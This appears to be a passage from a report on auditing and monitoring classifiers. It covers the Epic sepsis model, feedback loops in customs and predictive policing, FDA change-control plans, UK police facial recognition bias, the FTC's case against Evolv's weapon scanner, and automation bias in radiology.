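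The table is a guide only to simple cases, because few hospitals treat everyone or no one. More generally, it shows that we cannot tell from a change in accuracy whether patients are better off. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a trial that gives the model to randomly chosen clinicians and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other clinicians' patients.

### The Epic sepsis model

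Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic medical records, released a sepsis warning model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In an outside evaluation published in 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan examined 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019, with scores calculated every 15 minutes. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays. The model's AUC was 0.63. At a cut-off of 6, it raised an alert in 18% of all stays, with a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12%. In only 183 of the sepsis cases (7%) did the model flag a patient whom doctors had not treated with antibiotics in time.

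The disagreement with Epic was partly about labels. The evaluation defined sepsis by criteria from US public health and Medicare authorities, whereas the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute describes Epic's definition as based on sepsis-related treatment and care. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers calls Epic's use of billing codes imprecise. Such labels record what doctors did about sepsis, and version 1 of the tool also used antibiotics as an input.

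A test can also count an alert as a success when it came after the doctor had acted. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at noon and orders a blood culture and antibiotics, the classifier's score jumps at one o'clock and triggers an alert, and the patient meets the definition of sepsis at three. A test that accepts any alert before three o'clock counts this one as a success. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a study of 77,000 patients that measured this effect.

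| Predictions included | AUC |
|---|---|
| The whole hospital stay | 0.87 |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 |
| Before anyone ordered a blood culture | 0.53 |

The last figure is barely better than guessing. Van Amsterdam and colleagues point out that a low AUC like the one from 2021 could also mean that alerts had prevented some cases. The drop from 0.87 to 0.53 suggests a simpler explanation, that much of the model's apparent accuracy came from detecting the doctors' suspicion.

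Epic released version 2 of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can train on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 visits and stays at four US health systems. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1. When they counted only predictions made before doctors first ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test (a blood test often used when doctors suspect sepsis), the AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90. With the cut-off set for 60% sensitivity, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis.

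The alerts were live during this study, and a patient counted as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered a culture and antibiotics. An alert could therefore prompt the orders that later made it look correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the results, but note that the rate of sepsis did not change after version 2 arrived and that version 2 replaced an existing alert. However, version 1 could already have been influencing orders, so the unchanged rate shows only that version 2 did not add to the effect. The comparison also favours version 2, because staff saw its alerts while version 1 ran in the background.

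Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* by hiding the model's scores from staff. Across 198,494 visits and stays in one Massachusetts health system, version 2 of the model had an AUC of 0.89 under the definition used to train it, and 0.85 and 0.94 under two others. At a cut-off that found 82% of sepsis cases, it flagged 21% of all patients, and 11% of those flagged had sepsis.

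Dutta and colleagues report no significant loss of performance when they used only predictions made before doctors recognised sepsis. But the training definition timed sepsis from the first culture or antibiotics, so under that definition, excluding predictions made after those orders could hardly change the result. In a stricter test, they used only predictions made before the first lactate order, and the AUC fell to 0.75. Some of that fall may reflect a different mix of patients, because a measure that depends on sepsis prevalence rose at the same time.

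Measured performance also depends on whether the classifier is judged by patient stay or by individual prediction. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) also ran version 2 silently, without training it on local records. The AUC was 0.86 when they used each stay's highest score (for patients with sepsis, the highest in the eight hours before it began), but 0.62 when they judged each hourly prediction on whether sepsis followed within eight hours. There were 6 false alerts for every true one when counted by stay, and 24 when counted by hour. Muting further alerts for eight hours, as a hospital might do to spare its staff, lowered the hourly AUC to 0.53. Tuttle and colleagues suggest that early false alarms silenced useful later alerts.

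Version 2 is therefore clearly better than version 1, but none of these three studies measured whether it helps patients. Trials of other sepsis alerts show that this can be measured. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes a randomised trial at a Thai hospital in which 68.4% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour when an alert was used, compared with 60.1% without one.

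### Training on the classifier's own flags

Monitoring data often become training data, and the distortion can then grow with each round of training. In the hypothetical customs example below, contraband is equally common on two shipping routes, and officers can inspect 200 containers a month.

| | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|
| Containers a month | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Containers with contraband | 50 | 50 |
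| Month 1: inspected | 120 | 80 |
| Month 1: contraband found | 6 | 4 |
| Month 2: inspected | 200 | 0 |
| Month 2: contraband found | 10 | 0 |

After month 1, a developer labels the containers with finds "threat" and all the others "no threat". Route A now seems riskier, with 6 recorded threats against 4, but only because officers inspected it more. A classifier trained on these labels sends every inspection to route A in month 2. All the new finds therefore come from there, which seems to confirm the classifier. Route A's share of recorded threats rises from 60% to 100%, but officers still find only 10 of the 100 containers with contraband.

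When a classifier chooses which customs declarations to inspect, it can change the data it is judged by. *GraphFC* (2023), which presents a program for detecting undervalued imports, describes how customs administrations inspect the declarations that look most suspicious and leave most of the others unlabeled.

This kind of feedback loop is better known in policing. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and Neville, 2017) uses a mathematical model to prove why a program can keep sending officers to the same neighbourhoods regardless of the true crime rate. Including crimes reported by the public weakens the loop but does not remove it. *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019) cites work by Kristian Lum and William Isaac on the commercial program PredPol, which predicted crime hotspots in mainly Black neighbourhoods. Arrests there then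 became new training data. These studies show how the loop can arise, but not how much it has changed the work of any particular police force.

Ensign and colleagues found that changing the program's inputs could stop the loop and let it learn the true crime rates. In the customs example, dividing finds by inspections would work in month 1, since 6 out of 120 and 4 out of 80 are both 5%. By month 2, officers have stopped inspecting route B, so its rate for that month can't be calculated.

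The agency therefore has to select some inspections without the classifier. If it reserves 40 of the 200 monthly inspections for random selection, each route gets about 240 random inspections a year, and officers should find contraband in about 12 of them. The better the targeting, the more finds the agency gives up by reserving these inspections. If targeted inspections find contraband 15% of the time and random ones 5%, it gives up about four finds a month. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025), a paper on insurance claims, proposes instead that investigators usually pick the claims with the highest scores but give every claim some chance of selection. The developer must record those chances to weight the finds correctly.

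### A monitoring procedure

Before launch, the validator should set up two independently checked samples. One is a fixed set of past cases with known true states, which every new version of the classifier scores again. The other is a fresh random sample of current cases, including cleared ones, which staff check regardless of score. If results on the fixed set change, the software has changed. If results change only on the fresh sample, the cause is probably the cases, the equipment or the checks. Developers should keep the fixed set and at least part of each fresh sample out of training.

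The system should log each score with its time, the software version and the cut-off, whether anyone saw the alert, and what they did before and after it. Without those times, nobody could have discovered that the Epic sepsis model's best predictions came after doctors had acted. The log also shows whether staff respond to alerts. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one health system acknowledged only 13% of Epic's sepsis alerts in 2023. Alerts that staff ignore can't prevent much, so a fall in accuracy there would need an explanation other than successful prevention. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) describes a formal test of whether predictions are changing outcomes, and how to repeat it as conditions change.

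The validator should track changes in the inputs separately from changes in the labels. Inputs include patients' ages, the scanner model and the share of missing blood tests. For labels, the validator should track the share that are positive, who assigned them and under which rule. If a hospital's patient mix stays the same but recorded sepsis rises by a third, doctors may be ordering more cultures because of the alerts. Experts can help distinguish this from a real increase by reviewing a random sample of records under fixed criteria, without seeing the scores. Retraining is a reasonable response to a new scanner, but if the alerts have inflated the number of positive labels, retraining on those labels would build the error into the next version.

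The organisation should decide in advance what result will make it suspend the classifier and who can order the suspension. Suppose a border agency checks 2,000 randomly chosen cleared travellers each quarter and normally finds about two misses. It could suspend the classifier if it finds seven or more misses in a quarter. If nothing had changed, this would happen by chance in about 0.5% of quarters, but if misses became five times as common, it would happen in about 87%. A hospital also needs a rule based on patient outcomes, such as deaths among patients whose treatment the model affects. A fall in apparent positive predictive value should start an investigation, not an automatic shutdown, because it may mean that treatment is working.

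The validator should treat a retrained classifier as a new one, even if its name and purpose are the same, by updating the label record, testing the new version on both samples and choosing the cut-off again. In Wong and colleagues' study, the cut-off that gave 60% sensitivity ranged from 14 to 37 across the four health systems, so a score of 20 would have raised an alert in only one of them. Ideally, the new version first runs alongside the old one without issuing alerts. Staff will still be responding to the old version's alerts, so the validator should compare the two versions using the independently checked cases.

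### Planned updates under FDA rules

US regulators normally approve a medical device as it stands, and a significant change can require a new application. Since 2022, the law has let a company include a predetermined change control plan in its original application. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make the changes described in the plan without applying again, provided the device remains safe and effective. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA published final, non-binding guidance on such plans for AI in August 2025.

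An earlier version, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), sets out what a plan should contain. The company describes each planned change, explains how it will develop, test and introduce the change, and assesses the benefits and risks. The explanation covers data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures.

A company could use such a plan to commit to the procedure above, for example by promising to test each retrained version on randomly chosen, independently checked cases. But if it tests on labels that the classifier's own alerts helped to produce, a worse version could pass. Van Amsterdam and colleagues criticize the FDA's earlier principles for AI devices on related grounds, arguing that they focus on monitoring predictive performance when patients' outcomes matter more. TRIPOD+AI, a reporting checklist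 for studies of prediction models, has a similar gap. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* notes that it does not require researchers to report how predictions and the treatments that follow might affect later performance.

Many companies may not plan any monitoring. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* cites a finding that only about 9% of FDA-approved AI models in healthcare came with a plan for surveillance after launch.

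In September 2025, the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. According to Yoo and Bailey, in *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*, the FDA's questions covered which measures to use, where to get data, how users affect results, and what should trigger a closer look. Comments closed on December 1, 2025. The Congressional Research Service's June 2026 overview mentions the request but no guidance resulting from it. Congress has separately ordered the FDA to report on whether it needs new legal powers to oversee how AI devices perform after launch.

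## Auditing errors: wrong output, wrong label, wrong cut-off or wrong category

Monitoring finds individual cases that look wrong. For example, a random search finds a knife in a bag that the classifier cleared, or a traveller complains of being stopped on every trip. Somebody then has to work out what went wrong, because different errors need different repairs, and retraining, for instance, cannot correct wrong labels.

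### Four faults and the evidence for each

| Fault | Evidence | Who can fix it |
|---|---|---|
| The output departs from the label | People who apply the labelling rule without seeing the output reach a different answer, and an independent check supports them | The developer |
| The label is wrong | An independent check contradicts the recorded label, and the rule would have given the right one if the labeller had followed it properly | Whoever supplied the labels |
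| The cut-off is badly placed | The scores rank cases sensibly, but another cut-off would give a better balance of misses and false alarms | The organisation that uses the classifier |
| The category does not track the target condition | Labels that follow the rule correctly still put many cases on the wrong side, or nobody can name a target condition | Whoever decided what the classifier is for |

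The auditor first checks the logged input, since a blurred photograph or another patient's scan can produce a wrong output even when the classifier works properly. The auditor then finds out, if possible, whether the target condition was present before comparing the output with the label, since either may be wrong. Finally, two people apply the written labelling rule to the case without seeing the old label or the output.

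If the rule gives the true answer and the recorded label does not, the label is wrong. If the rule gives a false answer, the category is suspect. If the rule and the label are both right, the error is in the output or the cut-off. A score far on the wrong side of the cut-off suggests that the error is in the output.

A single case can't prove that a cut-off or a category is wrong, because every cut-off leaves some cases on the wrong side. The auditor needs a sample of similar cases, including a random selection of cleared ones, because complaints reveal few wrongly cleared cases.

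### Five disputed cases

The cases below are invented.

A hand search finds a kitchen knife in a bag that the classifier scored 0.04, below the cut-off of 0.50. Two inspectors review the stored scan, mixed in with others, and both mark the knife. Similar knives in the training data are labelled correctly, so the error is in the classifier's output, and the developer should find out why. If neither inspector had been able to see the knife, more training on inspectors' labels would not help, and the airport would need a scanner that shows such knives.

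A classifier flags a collapsed lung on a chest X-ray labelled "no collapsed lung". A CT scan taken 40 minutes later shows a collapse, and the radiologist who rereads the X-ray agrees, so the label was wrong. The hospital should correct it and then recheck a random sample of its other labels, including those the classifier agreed with.

A hospital patient deteriorates after scoring 5 on a warning system with a cut-off of 6. The auditor looks at the last 1,000 patients and finds that a cut-off of 5 would have caught 8 more who deteriorated and produced 40 more false alerts, or 5 for each extra patient caught. The doctors had agreed beforehand to accept up to 10, so the cut-off is too high. If lowering it would have produced 400 more false alerts, the miss would have been one the hospital had chosen to accept.

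A woman with five chronic illnesses doesn't qualify for extra care. The program predicted that she would cost little, and she did, because she lives far from a clinic and seldom sees a doctor. The output and the label are both correct. If many patients are in her position, cost is the wrong category for a scheme meant to identify patients in need, as Obermeyer and colleagues showed. Only the people running the scheme can change the category.

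In the last case, officers have searched a traveller three times because of a "high risk" score and found nothing. If the score means a 5% chance of carrying undeclared goods, and random searches confirm that rate, three fruitless searches are no evidence of a fault, because 86% of travellers with that score would have the same result if searched three times. But if the agency can't say what the traveller is at high risk of doing, the auditor has nothing to check and should record a fault in the category.

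### How a cut-off creates a category

Suppose a border agency is looking for 10 people among 10 million travellers, using a classifier with a sensitivity of 99% and a specificity of 99.9%. The classifier correctly flags about 10 travellers and, like the earlier network anomaly detector, raises about 10,000 false alarms. The table also shows this invented classifier at two higher cut-offs.

| Cut-off | Sensitivity | Specificity | Targets flagged | Others flagged | Positive predictive value |
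|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 99.9% | About 10 | About 10,000 | 0.1% |
| Middle | 80% | 99.99% | 8 | About 1,000 | 0.8% |
| High | 50% | 99.999% | 5 | About 100 | 4.8% |

There are always 10 targets, but the number of "suspicious travellers" is about 10,000, 1,000 or 100, depending on whether the cut-off is low, middle or high. When an official moves the cut-off from middle to low, about 9,000 people join the category, although nothing about them has changed.

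One way to choose a cut-off is to weigh the two kinds of mistake. Let p be the probability that a person with a given score is a target, M the harm done by missing a target, and F the harm done by a false alarm. Flagging the person does less expected harm than clearing them when (1 − p) × F is smaller than p × M, which means when

p > F / (F + M)

If the agency thinks a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a needless search, it should flag people whose p is above about 0.1%. By that standard, the low cut-off flags too many people. Moving to it from the middle cut-off catches about two more targets and flags 9,000 more innocent people, or roughly one target for every 4,700. About 0.1% of all travellers flagged at the low cut-off are targets, but the rule applies to each person's score, not to the average of everyone flagged.

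The formula requires a reliable p, but an agency that sees 10 targets in 10 million travellers will never have enough targets to estimate p near the cut-off. In practice, the number of staff may determine the cut-off. If officers can search 300 people a day, the agency flags the 300 travellers with the highest scores, so whether a traveller is labelled "high risk" depends on the scores of the others flying that day.

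### False matches in UK police tests

Facial recognition is easier to audit than a risk score because fingerprints or documents can usually settle who someone is.

British police use facial recognition software to compare a picture of an unknown suspect, often from a security camera, with about 19 million photographs taken in custody. The software scores how similar each pair is and returns the photographs that score above a cut-off. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), forces run about 25,000 of these searches a month on the Police National Database.

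*Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports tests of the software by the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute. The laboratory used 401 volunteers, recruited from acting agencies and the police cadets, and about 180,000 real custody photographs, divided equally between men and women and between Asian, Black and White people. It knew who the volunteers were, so it could tell which matches were right without relying on the software or a police officer. It ran 3,513 searches for people whose photograph was in the collection and 3,914 for people whose photograph was not, so any match in the second set was false.

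| Cut-off | Right person returned | False match, all | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At a cut-off of 0.80, a search for a Black woman who was not in the collection was almost 100 times as likely to return someone as a search for a White woman. At 0.90 the false matches disappeared, but the share of volunteers the software found now differed by race: 98% of Asian, 91% of White and 87% of Black volunteers.

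A false match may make a suspect of the person in the custody photograph. The laboratory estimated the demographic make-up of the people wrongly matched if searches followed the pattern of arrests. At a cut-off of 0.70, Black women would make up 9% of the wrong top candidates but account for about 1% of the arrests, while White men would make up 29% but account for 69% of the arrests.

Real searches are probably less accurate than these. Most of the volunteers' pictures were sharp, but Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that police had uploaded blurred images and images with several faces. The police collection is also about 100 times larger. As long as false matches are rare, their rate grows roughly in proportion to the number of stored photographs, so the 0.2% at a cut-off of 0.85 could become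 something like 20%. This estimate is rough because the real collection has a different mix of people.

Police chiefs had known about the bias since September 2024, as Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. The National Police Chiefs' Council raised the cut-off, which greatly reduced the bias but also lowered the share of searches that produced a potential match from 56% to 14%. It reversed the change a month later because forces complained of getting fewer leads.

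A potential match may be the wrong person, so that fall does not show how many criminals the police would have failed to identify. In the laboratory's test, raising the cut-off from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only about 7% of the correct matches. The loss would be greater with poor images, in which even the right person gets a low score. The police could have estimated how many criminals they would miss by following up a random sample of the leads that the higher cut-off removed and counting how many were correct. Wilding and Boffey mention no such count. They report that forces knew of no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, but nobody knows how many people police had questioned after a false match.

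The Home Office will not disclose the current cut-off, but it says the software returned the right person in over 99% of searches at the police's setting. In the laboratory's table, that rate corresponds to a cut-off of about 0.80 or lower.

The software was at fault as well as the cut-off, because better software could reduce the gap between groups while losing fewer correct matches. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that the police version dates from 2020 and that its maker has updated the product several times since. The Home Office has bought a replacement from another company, Idemia. Its separate *Summary* (2025) for that program reports high accuracy at settings with no significant difference between groups.

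The cut-off has the same effect in tests of live facial recognition, which compares passers-by with a watchlist. Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition* describes an earlier test of the Metropolitan Police's software that produced no false matches at cut-offs of 0.64 or above. At 0.58 and below, false matches disproportionately affected Black people.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) tested a newer program on video of volunteers walking through crowds in London and Cardiff. The laboratory checked whether differences between groups were statistically significant and, if so, whether the worst-affected group had more than 1 false alert per 1,000 passes, a limit taken from national police guidance. It judged the program "equitable" at a cut-off of 55. At 50, it judged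 the program equitable with a watchlist of 1,800 faces but not with one of 18,000, because a longer list produces more false alerts.

The favourable finding at 55 rests on very little evidence. Only three volunteers set off false alerts, and the published rates imply that one Black woman set off about five of the seven. With a watchlist of 18,000, the estimated rate for Black women was about 1 in 1,200, close to the limit, and its margin of error included rates well above that limit. No White volunteer set off a false alert. The test was too small to tell whether the groups' rates differ, so the "not significant" result does not show that the groups fare equally.

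### What Evolv's scanner counted as a weapon

It is also easy to check whether someone is carrying a knife, but a buyer can still be misled about what a scanner detects. Many US schools bought Evolv Express, a walk-through scanner that uses weak electromagnetic fields to sense the size, shape and composition of the objects people carry. *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) quotes advertising that promised screening without "stopping, removing coats or backpacks, or emptying pockets". ConsumerAffairs' *FTC sues Evolv over claims about its AI-powered security system* reports that the company also claimed the scanner would detect all weapons, ignore laptops and water bottles, outperform metal detectors and cut staffing costs by 70%.

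In November 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Evolv of making false or unsupported claims. Evolv's scanners had missed weapons in schools, including a seven-inch knife used in a stabbing, and had flagged harmless belongings.

Evolv's advertisements used "weapon" to mean any weapon, but its scanner flagged only objects whose measurements were similar enough to a weapon's at the setting in use. In 2023 Evolv introduced a more sensitive setting to catch more knives. Computing's *FTC moves against AI scanner company over deceptive claims* reports that the company admitted some knives could still get through, and that schools would probably have more false alarms and might need extra staff. Evolv also recommended conveyor belts for checking harmless items by hand. The FTC complained that all this made the system resemble the cheaper metal detectors it was supposed to improve on.

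An auditor could blame the cut-off for a missed knife if another setting would catch such knives without too many false alarms. The 2023 change suggests that size, shape and composition may not separate knives from everyday belongings well enough for any setting to do this. In that case, changing the cut-off could not deliver the category that Evolv advertised.

The settlement bars Evolv from making unsupported claims about detection. It also lets certain schools cancel contracts signed between April 1, 2022 and June 30, 2023 (KSL, *FTC settles with weapons detector company used in Utah schools*). Commissioner Holyoak supported the complaint but opposed the cancellations (*Holyoak concurring dissenting statement regarding Evolv*, 2024). Evolv denied wrongdoing (Government Technology, *FTC Slams Weapons-Detection Tech Firm Evolv for Marketing*).

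These terms govern what Evolv may claim but don't set how many knives its scanners must find. Many schools kept the scanners, and NYU Tandon's *Schools stick with Evolv after FTC action* describes satisfied customers who report successful detections, though missed weapons are seldom discovered.

### The argument that machine learning has no fixed standard of error

The police reversal fits Aradau and Blanke's argument in *Algorithmic Surveillance and the Political Life of Error*. They compare facial recognition with nineteenth-century methods of identifying suspects. In Paris, Alphonse Bertillon measured prisoners' bodies and set limits on how far two measurements of the same person could differ. Errors within those limits were acceptable, but larger ones could discredit the whole method.

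In neural network training, by contrast, error is the gap between the network's output and the data, and any error left after a round of training is a reason to collect more data and train again. For example, when critics showed that facial recognition worked badly on darker skin, companies began collecting faces on a large scale in Africa and Asia. Developers must also choose which errors to reduce, because a system that catches every suspect will flag more innocent people. Most systems let the user change that balance later. Aradau and Blanke conclude that machine learning "optimises" error rather than eliminating it.

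They argue that campaigners therefore cannot rely on high error rates to stop a system, because nobody has said what rate would be too high. The UK's data regulator complained that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition more than 50 times without explaining what would count as effective or when the pilot would end. An appeal court later faulted the same force for never checking its software for bias. The campaign group Big Brother Watch also objects that even an accurate system would threaten privacy.

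Amoore (2022) argues in *Machine learning political orders* that developers begin with the output they want, such as a cap on immigration, and adjust the model until it produces that output. This "retroactive design" reduces a political question to a choice of settings. In what Amoore calls the "indefinite trial", a model keeps adjusting to the people it is used on, so every failure is treated as a way to improve the model rather than as evidence against it. Amoore's earlier article, *The deep border* (2021), describes models that "make the world in their own image".

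Amoore's main example is a Home Office tool that rated visa applications as high, medium or low risk. Campaigners brought a legal challenge in 2020 because the tool used nationality, and the Home Office agreed to remove it. Amoore argues that a learning system could recreate the same pattern from an applicant's travel, family ties and time abroad. This is plausible because all three are related to nationality, but Amoore gives no measurements from the visa tool. An auditor could test the claim by comparing each nationality's ratings before and after the change.

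A good reply to both arguments is that an independent check gives "error" a meaning that does not depend on the training data, and a limit fixed in advance determines when a system has failed. The National Physical Laboratory's tests counted how often the software returned the wrong person, regardless of what the developers had trained it to minimise. The laboratory could test the police database software because it was a fixed version from 2020, not a model that changed with every face. Users do not always ignore errors, either. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) records that Essex Police paused live facial recognition after finding possible problems with accuracy and bias.

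The reply fails when the people who benefit from a loose cut-off can also move it. The police chiefs changed the cut-off after an independent test, then changed it back within weeks. The data regulator, the ICO, heard about the bias more than a year after they did, according to its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). The Home Office says that police can change the replacement software's national settings as "a matter of operational policy", so a good test result at one setting does not commit them to using it. In November 2026 it announced an independent watchdog in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). The watchdog could enforce a cut-off only if the law lets it see the settings and order a system to stop.

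An audit also can't show that a limit on false alerts is acceptable, only that a system meets it. On one of the test days in Oxford Street, about 35,000 people passed the cameras. A system that just met the limit of 1 false alert per 1,000 people would have wrongly picked out about 35 of them. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the police do to those people and what they gain by using the system.

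The reply is weakest where no independent check exists. When an official refuses a visa to a "high risk" applicant, nobody learns whether that person would have broken the rules. The same problem arises with defendants kept in jail. Unless the agency admits a random sample of high-risk applicants and tracks what they do, an "error" in the rating can only mean a departure from earlier ratings, much as Aradau and Blanke describe.

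## What a human reviewer can and cannot correct

When organisations doubt a classifier, many have a person review its output. How much the reviewer can correct depends mostly on what evidence they have beyond the classifier's input.

An airport officer can open a flagged bag, and a doctor can order a biopsy. These independent checks can reveal an error whatever its cause. An inspector who only looks at the same X-ray image has no new evidence. That inspector may notice that the software mistook a belt buckle for a knife, but can't find an item that the image doesn't show.

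Some reviewers have also learned the convention behind the labels. A doctor who checks a sepsis alert against the Sepsis-3 criteria can catch an arithmetic mistake, but will agree with every alert that applies the criteria correctly, even when the criteria fit the patient poorly.

The example of 10,000 bags in the first section helps show how informative a reviewer's agreement with the classifier is. The classifier flagged 585 bags, and 90 of them held a prohibited item, so a flagged bag had about a 15% chance of holding one. Suppose a reviewer looks at the flagged images and confirms 80% of the correct flags.

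| Share of the 495 false alarms that the reviewer also confirms | Bags confirmed | Chance that a confirmed bag holds an item |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 97 | 74% |
| 50% | 320 | 23% |
| 80% | 468 | 15% |

If the reviewer's mistakes have different causes from the classifier's, the top row is realistic and review helps a lot. If the same shapes mislead both, the result is closer to the bottom row, where the reviewer's agreement adds no information. In every row, the reviewer also rejects 18 of the 90 correct flags and nobody checks the 10 bags with items that the classifier cleared, so sensitivity falls from 90% to 72%. Reviewers who see only flagged cases can remove false alarms but can't find the classifier's misses.

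### Following wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over other evidence. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, measured it in 27 radiologists, who rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed an AI system was suggesting a category for each mammogram, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first 10 suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The years of experience in the table come from AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023).

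| Radiologists | Average experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 2.8 years | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 5.4 years | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 15.2 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The drop is very large, but part of it may reflect help from the right suggestions, because the comparison is with cases where the suggestion was right rather than cases with no suggestion. *Augmentation or erosion?* also cautions against applying the figures directly to practice, since the system was simulated and was wrong in 30% of the later cases. If a real tool made fewer mistakes, reviewers might trust it more and scrutinize its mistakes less.

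AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study of readers' eye movements that found a more direct sign of reduced scrutiny. When the AI failed to mark a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%, and they spent less time looking at the image, so they did not make full use of the evidence on the screen.

Experience seems to help more in some tasks than in others. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* had nine readers assess 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the software wrongly marked an aneurysm, the inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings with the software and 19 of 30 without it. The very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 either way. The study is small, but it suggests that the steep drop in performance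 in the mammography experiment is not inevitable.

### Two readings of the same image

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested whether radiologists gain from accurate advice. They recruited 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. Each radiologist read some X-rays alone, some with an AI program's probabilities, some with the patient's clinical history, and some with both. They measured accuracy by agreement with a panel of five chest specialists.

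The program agreed with the panel more closely than 78% of the radiologists did. Its AUC was 0.85, and an ideal combination of its predictions with a radiologist's would have reached 0.88. Seeing the predictions moved the radiologists' estimates about 18% closer to the program's, but their average accuracy did not improve. The predictions made the radiologists more accurate when the program gave a condition a very low probability, and less accurate when it gave an intermediate one.

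Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two errors. The radiologists gave the program's prediction too little weight overall and treated it as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray.

The second error, counting the same evidence twice, can be large. Suppose 10% of patients have a disease, and a certain shadow is six times as common in patients who have it as in those who don't. A radiologist who sees the shadow should put the chance of disease at 40%. If the program flags the patient because of the same shadow, the chance is still 40%. A radiologist who treats the flag as a separate finding, also six times as common in the disease, will put the chance at 80%. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* describes something similar among trainee radiologists. When the AI changed their confidence but not their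 rating, the main reason they gave was that they trusted the AI more than their first judgement.

Clinical histories improved the radiologists' accuracy, reducing their average distance from the panel's verdicts by 4%. This fits the idea that reviewers help most when they know something the classifier doesn't. But the panel had read the same histories, so some of the gain may come from the radiologists and the panel having the same information. Later scans or biopsies would be needed to show that the histories brought the radiologists' judgments closer to the patients' actual conditions.

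Agarwal and colleagues calculate that most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the program alone, and few to a radiologist who sees the program's output. Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the team, made a similar argument with the cardiologist Eric Topol in an editorial described in RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025). According to Applied Radiology's *Reimagining AI in Radiology*, one of the three arrangements they propose lets AI handle routine cases alone and sends ambiguous or critical ones to radiologists. This avoids the errors people make when they combine two readings, but the hospital would still have to check some routine cases at random to find what the AI missed.

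### Tools that radiologists questioned and tools they ignored

In both reading experiments, the researchers decided what the radiologists saw. *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) instead reports on ten months of observing 40 radiologists at work in three departments of a US hospital. Each department had an AI tool that gave results without reasons. The radiologists formed their own opinion before opening the tool's result, and the two differed in most of the observed cases.

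Radiologists looking for lung cancer took these disagreements seriously. They could view CT scans in thin slices and at different contrasts, and they often had older scans for comparison. After the tool marked three spots that one radiologist had not reported, he examined each again, rejected one and added the other two to his diagnosis.

The breast radiologists each assessed more than 100 patients a day, spent under three minutes on a case, and mostly dismissed the tool's extra marks as false alarms. Radiologists who estimated children's bone age had only one hand X-ray and a book of reference images. When the tool's estimate differed from theirs, they looked at the same images again and rarely changed their minds.

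Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that three things encourage people to question a result properly: a tool that reduces their uncertainty, enough time, and plenty of other evidence. The study can't separate their effects, because the lung department had more than one of them. It also can't show which department made the best diagnoses, because the researchers did not have the patients' long-term outcomes. A breast radiologist who ignored a mark may well have been right. The researchers also warn that radiologists who regularly change their minds to agree with a tool may reproduce its errors.

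A reviewer who ignores a tool or defers to it produces no new evidence about whether its output was right, so the review does not help validate the tool.

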